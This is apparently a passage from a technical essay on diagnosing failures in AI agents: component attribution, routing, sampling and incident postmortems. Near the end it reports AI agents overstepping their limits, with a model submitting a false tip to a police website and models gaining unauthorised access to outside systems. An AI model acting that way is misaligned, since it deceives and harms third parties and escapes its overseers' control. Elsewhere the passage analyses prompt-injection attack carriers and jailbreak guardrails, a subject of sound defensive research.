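Live web search changes from day to day, which makes it hard to keep the rest of a research agent fixed. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, dealt with this by building a benchmark of 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They paired each of several models with two retrievers, BM25, which matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares vectors:

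| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |

The better retriever helped GPT-4.1 most. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, so better search results had little chance to help it. GPT-5 searched more than 20 times per question and could probably make up for some poor results by searching again. The retriever's Shapley share therefore depends on which model the system starts with. In the move from GPT-4.1 with BM25 to GPT-5 with the better retriever, the retriever accounts for 17.5 of the 55.5 points gained. When the system starts with Qwen3-32B instead, the retriever accounts for 10.5 of 66.6 points.

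When Chen and colleagues gave the models all the relevant documents, GPT-4.1 reached 93.5% and Qwen3-32B reached 83.3%. Not all of this gain can be credited to replacing the retriever, because the models also no longer had to write queries or decide when to stop searching. For Qwen3-32B, those tasks were probably a larger problem than the retriever.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, ran a real counterpart of the shop's test on the same questions:

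| | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Ideal retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% | 94.7% |

Here the gains are nearly additive. Ideal retrieval alone gains 57.5 points, the larger model alone gains 5.2, and together they gain 61.8, so the interaction is less than one point. The Shapley shares are about 57 and 5 points. Overlap between repairs therefore needs to be measured in each system.

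Ideal retrieval can also expose a problem in the next component. Lu and colleagues translated the supporting documents so that each question's evidence was in one of 12 languages, but kept the questions in English. Even when given all the evidence, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 90.4% to 77.6% accuracy, so the model had trouble using the documents as well as finding them.

A component's settings can matter as much as its type. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) rescored tests with GPT-5 in which BM25, which matches words, reached 58.3% accuracy and the vector retriever reached 73.0%. They then kept GPT-5 and BM25 but tuned BM25 for long documents, let each search collect up to 1,000 results instead of five, and gave the agent separate tools for searching, browsing and reading. Accuracy rose to 74.6%. Much of BM25's lower score was apparently due to the old setup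 rather than to word matching, though the result doesn't show which change mattered most because they were all made together.

### When a replacement changes nothing

A component can be faulty even if replacing it brings no gain, because a later component may fail to use the improvement. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) gives the example of a program that invests in a simulated market. The program contains no language model, but its components also form a chain. A detector guesses whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, a generator uses the guess to produce possible future returns, and an optimiser chooses the investments.

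Replacing the detector's estimate with the truth changed the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) by only 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.15. Bypassing the generator raised the ratio from 0.47 to 1.14. The generator had preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so most of the benefit of a perfect detector could not reach the optimiser. Alzahrani therefore treats a gain as evidence of a bottleneck but records the detector's result as "unresolved". Similarly, if the shop's retriever passed on expiry dates but the small model did not use them, the success rate would not change until the shop also replaced the model or its instructions.

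Removing components one at a time can also be misleading because one component may compensate for the loss of another. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tests a team of agents on 116 smartphone tasks. Success fell by 26 points when the work was not split between agents. Removing any other single mechanism made no significant difference, yet together those mechanisms added 11.7 points (95% interval 2 to 21). Some of them may be interchangeable, or their separate effects may be too small to detect in two runs of each task.

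Replacing every listed component with an ideal one shows whether the list is complete. In *PAIR* (2026), a household robot with an ideal plan and ideal physical execution completed all 40 test episodes, so planning and execution accounted for all the failures in that set. The shop can't conclude the same from its 92%, because the larger model isn't ideal. The remaining 8% could come from the model, the order tool or the instructions.

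### More than two components

With more components, the Shapley share of component *i* is an average over every set *S* of components that the shop might already have replaced:

*shareᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]*

Here *n* is the number of components, |*S*| is the number of components in the set *S*, and *v* is the success rate. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*. With two components, both fractions are 1/2, which gives the shop's 13 and 9.

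Each additional component doubles the number of versions to test. With 500 questions, five components require 16,000 runs (32 versions), and ten require 512,000 (1,024 versions). Replacing the components in a random sample of orders and averaging the gains takes fewer runs. Shah pairs each random order with its reverse, so that a step early in one order comes late in the other. *AgentSHAP* (2025) uses random sampling to estimate how much each of an agent's tools contributes to its responses.

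Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, studied four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in every module and tested all 16 combinations of keeping it or replacing it with a stronger one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, reasoning accounted for 46 of the 60 points gained on operating-system tasks, but action accounted for 66 of the 80 points gained on formal proofs. A module's share on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of its share on another.

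The shares also changed when Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model in a robot task. For reasoning, 92% of pairs of replacement models kept the same ranking, but for reflection only 58% did, compared with 50% expected by chance. Combining the modules with the highest shares from different models beat every single model at online shopping, with 43.3% against 37.5%. On mathematics, however, the combination reached 83.8%, below the 86.6% from using Qwen2.5 throughout, so a high share in one combination doesn't guarantee that a module will work well in another.

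Components can have negative shares. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions to Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require several facts, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Addition | Shapley share |
|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

Over ten repetitions, the agent with only tools averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five additions 0.177. The result depended on the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the tested combinations scored about the same. These additions were mostly instructions in the prompt, so additions built as separate programs might behave differently.

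Liu also found that a formula with one fixed effect per component predicted the scores better than one with an extra term for each pair, and concluded that developers can assess components independently. That conclusion seems too strong. Tools alone explain about 86% of the variation among the 32 scores, so a simple formula would fit well even if the other four components interacted. The versions without tools also lacked the command for submitting an answer, which makes tools' share look larger.

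### The ideal router

An ideal router sends each question to a model that will answer it correctly. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares ten routing methods across 33 models and 21 sets of questions. On this benchmark, the best single model averaged 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the ideal router 91.6%, according to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026). Better training seems unlikely to close this gap, because *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods and found that more data, larger encoders and fuller training added only 1.24 points on average.

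Part of the gap may be an illusion, however. Suppose two models each answer a certain question correctly half the time. A router that has to choose one of them can't do better than 50%. If a benchmark records one answer from each model and counts the question as solved when either is right, its ideal router scores 75%. With success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the two quantities are:

*best single choice = max(p₁, p₂)*

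*at least one right = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) had three models answer 500 mathematics problems 30 times each. The best single model was right 96.13% of the time. Choosing the best model for each problem would raise that to 97.40%, a gain of 1.27 points. Counting a problem as solved if any model was right added another 0.59 points, which no router that chooses one model per problem could achieve. An ideal router based on one answer per model would have scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers the benchmark recorded.

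Even the 1.27 points may be too high, because Chen used the same answers to choose the best models and to score them. A model that got lucky on a question looks like the right choice for it. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this bias the "optimizer's curse" and corrects for it. The shop could avoid it by running each model several times on each question, then using half the runs to choose a model and the other half to score the choice.

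### Guard models

A guard model needs two test sets, one of harmless requests and one of attacks, because a guard that allows everything would get the best possible score on harmless requests alone.

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard and 59.2% with Llama Guard checking what the agent perceived. It completed 45.2% when another guard, EMBGuard, checked its plans, and 50.7% when EMBGuard also received its camera image. The losses closely followed the false-alarm rates of the three guarded setups, which were 2.7%, 26.8% and 18.1%. If EMBGuard raised no false alarms, the agent could therefore complete up to 17 percentage points more of the safe tasks.

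A guard's benefit appears in the other test set. *MAS-Guard* (2026) adds layers of guards to teams of agents. Without the checks on the whole team, the layer that checks individual agents reduced the success rate of one group of attacks from 44.6% to 15.0%, and of another from 34.5% to zero. The two test sets measure different things, so to give a guard a single Shapley share, the shop would have to decide how many blocked customers one prevented attack is worth.

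### Faults that spread through agentic retrieval

Researchers can also replace a component's output with a worse one and count how often the system still succeeds. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) did this with agents that search several times before answering. Each search, or hop, can depend on the previous one's results. The researchers took runs that had ended in a correct answer, inserted a fault at a chosen hop, and let the agent continue from there.

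Their benchmark has seven faults:

| Fault | What changes at the chosen hop |
|---|---|
| Empty retrieval | The search returns nothing |
| Irrelevant documents | The search returns passages on another subject |
| Query drift | The agent searches for the wrong thing |
| False premise | The evidence contains a false claim |
| Stale evidence | The evidence contains outdated information |
| Content corruption | One fact in a relevant document is wrong |
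| Early termination | The agent has to answer too soon |

Agents often recovered from faults. In the main experiment, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the first, second, fourth and fifth faults in the table, 82% to 84% of runs still ended in a right answer. With a single changed fact, agents recovered about 70% of the time at the first two hops and 27% at the third, though the last figure comes from only 48 runs.

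For the runs that failed, Pothuru and colleagues asked four methods to name the hop with the inserted fault. All four had access to the right answer, which a company investigating a complaint may not have:

- **Coverage** names the first hop whose documents contain too few words from the right answer.
- **A judge** is a language model that reads the whole trace.
- **Frozen repair** repeats one search with clean documents, leaves the later hops as they were, and checks whether the answer improves.
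- **Regeneration** makes the same repair but lets the agent redo all the later hops.

| Method | Hop 1 (43 runs) | Hop 2 (36 runs) | Hop 3 (21 runs) | Changed fact at hop 2 (51 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge | 26% | 25% | 43% | 49% |
| Frozen repair | 51% | 25% | 48% | 59% |
| Regeneration | not tested | not tested | not tested | 14% |

The coverage method's 91% is less impressive than it looks, because the method named the first hop in 96% of all failures in the main experiment. Early documents often lack the final answer even when nothing is wrong with them. The first three columns come from largely different questions, so they don't show how accuracy changes with depth for the same question.

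Frozen repair scored higher than the judge on changed facts, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Both were right in 19 of the 51 runs and both were wrong in 15. Of the other 17, frozen repair was right in 11 and the judge in 6. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (*p* = 0.33). Frozen repair also used more tokens per correct diagnosis, 5,750 against the judge's 3,960.

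Frozen repair keeps the old third hop, so if the agent based that search on a false result from the second, correcting the second hop may still leave the answer wrong. Regeneration avoids this, but like resampling an early step, it can wrongly attribute a later mistake to an early hop. Both methods tried the earliest hop first and stopped at the first success, which may have favoured early hops. In the changed-fact tests they could try only two hops, so those tests don't measure how well they find faults at a third.

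Pothuru and colleagues did not rerun the agents from the same points without a fault, so some of the failures may not have come from the inserted faults. The recovery rates also may not apply to the shop, because the document collection in these tests stayed clean and a later search could find the correct fact. The shop's expired policy is in the index, so another search for the returns policy would probably find it again.

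## Drawing conclusions about the whole system from many traces

Pothuru and colleagues chose which faults to insert, so their results can't show how often such faults occur in practice. The shop needs to learn that from its own traces, which number about a million a day. Moshkovich and Zeltyn recommend turning traces into metrics that a team can break down by time, type of task and component. They also suggest looking for change points, where a metric shifts abruptly.

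The usual summaries all need information that the failed traces alone don't contain:

| Summary | Example question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per component | How often do searches return an expired policy? | A denominator: the number of searches |
| Labels from a model | How many answers were wrong? | A sample of labels that people have checked |
| Clusters | What kinds of question fail most? | Successful requests sorted into the same clusters |
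| Comparison of versions | Did the new prompt make answers worse? | A comparison group: similar requests handled by the old version |

If the shop keeps some kinds of trace more often than others, it also has to apply the sampling weights before calculating any of these.

### Rates and their denominators

Suppose 500 of the day's million requests failed, and the retriever had returned an expired document in 20 of them. Whether expired documents are a problem depends on how many requests received one:

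| Requests with an expired document | Of these, failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0.05% |

If 40 requests in total had an expired document, half of them failed, and expired documents are a serious risk. If 40,000 did, those requests failed exactly as often as requests in general, so there is no evidence that expired documents cause failures. An engineer who reads only failed traces would see the same 20 cases either way.

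Successful runs can contain many apparent causes of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that researchers developing the MAST taxonomy often found verification failures in successful runs. A team that counted these errors only in failed runs would probably overestimate the harm they do.

The denominator should also match the component. If the assistant calls the order tool in a tenth of requests, dividing the tool's errors by all requests makes its error rate look a tenth of what it is. Retries cause a similar problem, because a tool can fail in 30% of calls and still succeed in nearly every request.

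### Labels assigned by a model

Nobody can read a million traces a day, so companies often have a model label them. When failures are rare, most of the answers the model flags as wrong may be right. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. If 500 of the day's million answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 9,995 right ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged answers are actually wrong.

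The shop can correct the total if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let *q* be the share of answers the judge flags, *s* the share of wrong answers it catches, and *f* the share of right answers it flags. The true failure rate *r* is then:

*r = (q − f) / (s − f)*

With the judge's real error rates, this gives 0.05%, or 500 failures. But if the shop believed *f* was 0.9% instead of 1%, it would calculate about 1,760 failures. To measure *f* to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 right answers. A judge like this is therefore better for finding traces to read than for counting rare failures.

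Comparing two versions with the same judge removes some of this error, but only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both. Advani found that confident closing messages misled judges. A new prompt that made the shop's assistant sound more confident could therefore lower the number of alarms without improving any answers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which the raw count of flagged transcripts would have been alarming. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every message people had sent while the filters were off. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts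 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

People can find the model's false alarms by reading the transcripts it flagged, but to find what it missed, they also need to read a random sample of those it didn't flag. If they read *n* unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). For a sample of 300, that is about 1%, or 10,000 bad transcripts per million unflagged.

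### Clusters of similar requests

Clustering sorts traces into groups without predefined categories. A program typically turns each conversation, or a short summary of it, into a vector and groups nearby vectors together. A model then names each group. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to count, such as repeated complaints about laptops returned after two weeks.

A large cluster of failures doesn't necessarily indicate a high failure rate. If questions about returns make up 30% of the shop's failures, they may also make up 30% of its questions. Cluster names also need checking, because a group called "returns refused in error" might contain many refusals that were correct. Someone has to read examples from the middle and the edges of the group before anyone acts on its name.

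In a pilot called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic ran cluster analyses of conversations with Claude for outside partners. Each run drew a new sample from a fixed period in April and May 2026. For Claude Code, Anthropic chose a period that included a model release, so that METR, which evaluates AI models, could compare usage before and after. Staff reviewed every cluster by hand for quality and privacy before sharing the results.

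The pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and its Claude Code sample contained only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The clusters may therefore poorly represent how businesses use Claude. Differences between the weeks before and after the release could also come from other changes, such as a change in who was using the product.

### When the better model looks worse

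Even accurate failure rates can mislead if the components handle different requests. Suppose the shop reviews 2,000 requests, and a person marks each question as easy or hard without knowing which model answered it. The router sends most easy questions to the small model and most hard ones to the large model:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 27 of 900 failed (3%) | 40 of 100 failed (40%) | 67 of 1,000 failed (6.7%) |
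| Large model | 1 of 100 failed (1%) | 198 of 900 failed (22%) | 199 of 1,000 failed (19.9%) |

The large model fails about three times as often overall, yet it does better on both kinds of question. A manager who saw only the last column might get rid of it, and the assistant would then give many more wrong answers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen because an overall rate is a weighted average, and the two models have different weights:

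*small model: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%*

*large model: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 22% = 19.9%*

Difficulty is a confounder here, which means that it affects both the choice of model and the chance of failure. The shop can adjust for it by giving both models the same weights. Half of the 2,000 questions are easy, so the adjusted rates are 21.5% for the small model and 11.5% for the large one. The same figures give an estimate for other ways of routing:

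| Routing | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| Small model for everything | 21.5% |
| Current router | 13.3% |
| Small model for all easy questions, large for all hard ones | 12.5% |
| Large model for everything | 11.5% |

A router that sorted questions perfectly would score within one point of the large model while sending it only half of the questions.

These estimates depend on the labels "easy" and "hard" capturing everything that influenced both the router and the outcome, which they probably don't. The router must have treated the 100 easy questions it sent to the large model as hard, and they may have been harder than the other 900. Likewise, the 100 hard questions it sent to the small model may have been easier than the other hard ones. If so, the adjusted rates understate the large model's advantage.

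Adjusting for the router's difficulty score wouldn't solve this. If the router sends every question scoring below 0.40 to the small model and the rest to the large one, questions with the same score always go to the same model, so the traces contain no equally scored questions on which to compare the two.

The shop should also avoid adjusting for things that happen after the router chooses a model. If the large model gives better answers because it searches more often, comparing only requests with the same number of searches would remove part of the advantage the shop wants to measure.

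### Random assignment

The shop can settle the matter by choosing the model at random for each new request, regardless of difficulty. On average, both models then get the same mix of easy and hard questions, and of everything else that might matter, including things nobody recorded. The comparison therefore no longer depends on difficulty labels.

At the failure rates in the example, the shop should expect about 215 failures in 1,000 requests to the small model and 115 in 1,000 requests to the large one. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 13. The interval allows for the possibility that one model gets slightly harder questions by chance.

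The experiment sends many hard questions to the small model, so the shop should expect about 330 failures in 2,000 requests, compared with 266 under the current router. It could reduce the harm by randomising only 5% of its traffic, which would still provide 50,000 requests a day, and letting the router handle the rest. The router's span should record that the choice was random and what the probabilities were, so that later analysts can separate these requests from the others.

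If conversations last several turns, the shop should assign each conversation to a single model. Otherwise the small model might work from a good plan the large one made, or the large model might work from the small one's mistakes.

Random assignment is also the best way to compare two versions of a prompt or an index. If a new version replaces the old one, a difference between this week's failure rate and last week's may be partly due to a sale, a holiday or a change by the model's vendor. Running both versions on stored questions, as in component substitution, also avoids this problem, but stored questions may no longer resemble what customers ask.

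### The ActBench example

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a misleading share in data from ActBench, an agent safety benchmark with 300 tasks. Each task has a harmless version and a version with a hidden attack. They asked which carrier (the place that contains the attack text) leads to the most unsafe actions.

At first glance the answer was clear. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack succeeded, the text had arrived in a response from an outside service. But of the 266 task pairs whose carrier they could label, 84.6% used service responses. Each pair supplied 60 attack runs, so services would have dominated the total even if the carrier made no difference:

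| | Service responses | Local files, memory and tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Task pairs | 225 | 41 |
| Attack runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 | 1,389 |
| Success rate | 57.9% | 56.5% |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp then adjusted for the attack method and the type of unsafe behaviour, and got an odds ratio of 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The odds of an attack are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, and a ratio of 1 means that the carriers are equally dangerous. The data therefore fit a moderate effect in either direction. Only one attack method appeared with both types of carrier, which left few comparable tasks.

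The order reversed when the researchers counted only runs where they could find the attack text in the transcript. In those runs, attacks succeeded 58.5% of the time through services and 65.8% through local sources. However, the researchers could find the text in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local ones, and many attacks succeeded in runs where they couldn't find it. The difference could therefore come from which runs they could include.

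On the harmless versions of the tasks, agents failed 13.5% in the service group and 8.8% in the local group. These versions contained no attack, so the tasks themselves must have differed in some way.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp set minimum standards for the comparison before calculating any of these results. One was that they locate the attack text in at least 70% of each group's runs. The local group fell 17 runs short, so they declared the comparison impossible to evaluate. Their check on the carrier labels is less convincing. A language model agreed with all 50 labels it reviewed, but it could see each label before answering.

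### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long prompts | September 4, with rollout until September 18 |
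| Output corruption | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

Anthropic gives detailed figures only for the routing error. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

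The figures of 0.8% and 30% are compatible because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of users. Even at a constant 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going wrong. The requests weren't independent, because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message. Some users therefore got many poor answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted one another.

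Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month. On September 12, Anthropic announced in its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. The routing error had begun 38 days earlier.

### Why evaluations and records missed the faults

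Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups of users first. The evaluations didn't capture the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the bad answers hard to examine. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

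An average can hide a small fault. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of answers are normally bad, but 20% are bad when they come from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises to only 5.12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, Anthropic would have to grade about 520,000 answers from before the fault and the same number from after it. If each record included the type of server, grading about 75 answers from each type would be enough.

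A customer's own traces would probably not have helped much. They could show the time, the model's name and the text, but the customer had no way of knowing which of Anthropic's servers had answered.

The bug in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, was especially hard to diagnose. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround after noticing that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, it fixed what it thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug, which the workaround had hidden, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.

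The approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The problem could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, so replaying a customer's request could easily have missed the problem.

Users' examples helped Anthropic separate the faults. Engineers first saw the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. They wrote a small program that reproduced the bug on Google's AI chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

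Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also planned to run quality checks continuously on the live service, where they could detect a routing error that doesn't exist in a test environment.

### Breaking the results down by hardware

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an upgraded feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. The team also trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to details such as the software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster and hardware.

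Retention measures whether people keep using a product, which is only an indirect sign of answer quality. Searching through many breakdowns also produces false leads. In 200 comparisons with no real differences, about 10 would appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance. OpenAI therefore had good reason to also run separate evaluations on each type of hardware. The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, and the retention analysis gave this finding some support. OpenAI then removed those machines.

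The investigation found no single large cause. One contributing factor was compaction, in which Codex summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. The share of sessions using it had been growing, and evaluations confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session. The growing share alone would have been weak evidence, since people may use compaction more when tasks are long and difficult.

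The team also found a subtle bug in the code that keeps Codex's output to a required format, and later confirmed that it explained users' reports of Codex switching languages mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so it would barely have changed an overall success rate.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a comparable problem in the spring of 2026, this time in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

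| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after an hour's inactivity | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. A graph of overall quality would have combined their effects. The service Anthropic sells directly to developers was unaffected, so Anthropic could rule out one large group of causes early. This comparison suggested that the problem was in the product around the model.

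Neither evaluations nor employees' own use reproduced the problems at first. The reasoning bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. The affected requests could no longer reuse cached input and probably used up users' allowances faster. A chart of cached tokens, split by whether the session had been idle, might have revealed the bug sooner.

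In several weeks of testing, Anthropic had seen no decline from the instruction to keep replies short. During the investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops this small are easy to miss. If a model normally solves 70% of tasks, detecting a fall to 67% takes about 3,800 separate tasks for each version, though running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

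The silent declines in Claude's answers lasted for weeks, whereas a failure at OpenAI on June 2, 2026, which gave customers error codes, delays and failed logins, lasted two and a quarter hours.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

A record can also contain a clear example of bad behaviour long before anyone reads it. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models on outside websites. In one case, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the main dates:

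| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report |

It took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Their site had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

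According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. This evidence had existed since July, and Anthropic could study it once somebody looked at the transcript.

An automatic check for broken rules might still have passed the run, because the instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data but didn't mention submitting forms. A list of every form the models had submitted would have included the false murder tip even if nobody had foreseen one. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic found such events in a review of its evaluation transcripts, which began in July after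 an incident at OpenAI. Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such behaviour automatically.

The review had already found more serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic said in a later assessment that it had found these by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that the scan had missed some relevant ones. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

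Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A method that detects only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 40. The test is also weaker because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

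In a letter about these incidents, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The shop would need to answer the same questions. If one of its million traces each day contained a harmful action and staff read 200 random traces a day, they would need almost 14 years on average to find the first one. With a daily list of every refund, cancellation and submitted form, they could find it the next morning if someone were assigned to read the list.

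## Whether traces explain behaviour or only record it

An engineer who has read the laptop trace, replayed it and compared it with many others might say that the traces explain the wrong answer. That could mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | For the laptop question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The retriever returned an expired policy, and the assistant said no | A complete and accurate record |
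| Why this output followed | The model said no because of the 14-day limit in the expired policy | The recorded text, and a test of whether the limit made the difference |
| What would have happened otherwise | Without the expired policy, the assistant would have said yes | Repeated replays with and without the change |
| Why the system behaves as it does overall | Expired policies cause a certain share of the shop's wrong answers | Many requests, a comparison group and a change to the system |

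One of these claims can be true while another is false. Deleting the expired policy might turn the answer into a yes only because the current policy then moves up the list. In that case, the assistant would have said yes without the expired policy, but the 14-day limit would not be the reason it said no. Even a well-tested account of the laptop answer reveals little about the shop's other 499 failures that day.

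### Explanations built from traces alone

Companies that sell tracing tools tend to make the strongest claims about what traces can explain. Sentry promises in *Agent Tracing* that when an evaluation finds a drop in quality, "the trace tells you why". This is often true of failures that produce an error message. If an order lookup times out and the assistant replies that it can't find the order, the error message is usually enough to explain the reply, because an engineer can read in the code how the program handles a timeout.

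Traces show how often a tool fails, but how many runs end badly also depends on what the agents do next. Sentry gives the example of a tool that fails 5% of the time and so causes 1 in 20 agent runs to produce bad output. That holds only if each run calls the tool once and the agent never recovers. With three calls per run, about 14% of runs would include a failure, and if agents recovered in 80% of those, fewer than 3% of all runs would end badly.

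*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a proposal for how to design agent systems, also argues that a record of such a system's behaviour is more useful in practice than an account of the model's internals. An engineer can remove a document from an index, but can do little with the knowledge that a particular attention head was active.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates explanations for ordinary users from traces alone. The program splits the user's goal into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement is settled, and whether the agent's own notes or a tool's output support that. Four of the eight combinations are mismatches, such as treating a requirement as settled with no evidence. Human judges rated the program's explanations as more faithful than those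 from a model that received only the trace and a request to explain it.

"Faithful" here means that an explanation matches the trace. Vineis and colleagues assume that the trace contains enough information to reconstruct what the agent did, and they don't check whether the agent's answer was right. In the laptop trace, the retriever's first passage supports a 14-day limit and the model acted on that limit, so their program would probably report no mismatch, and its explanation would describe the trace accurately but miss the problem.

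### The case for requiring an executed change

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They accept a claim that part of an agent's history caused a failure only if someone has changed that part and rerun the agent, with a replay certificate for the restored state, or has estimated the effect using a method validated against such experiments.

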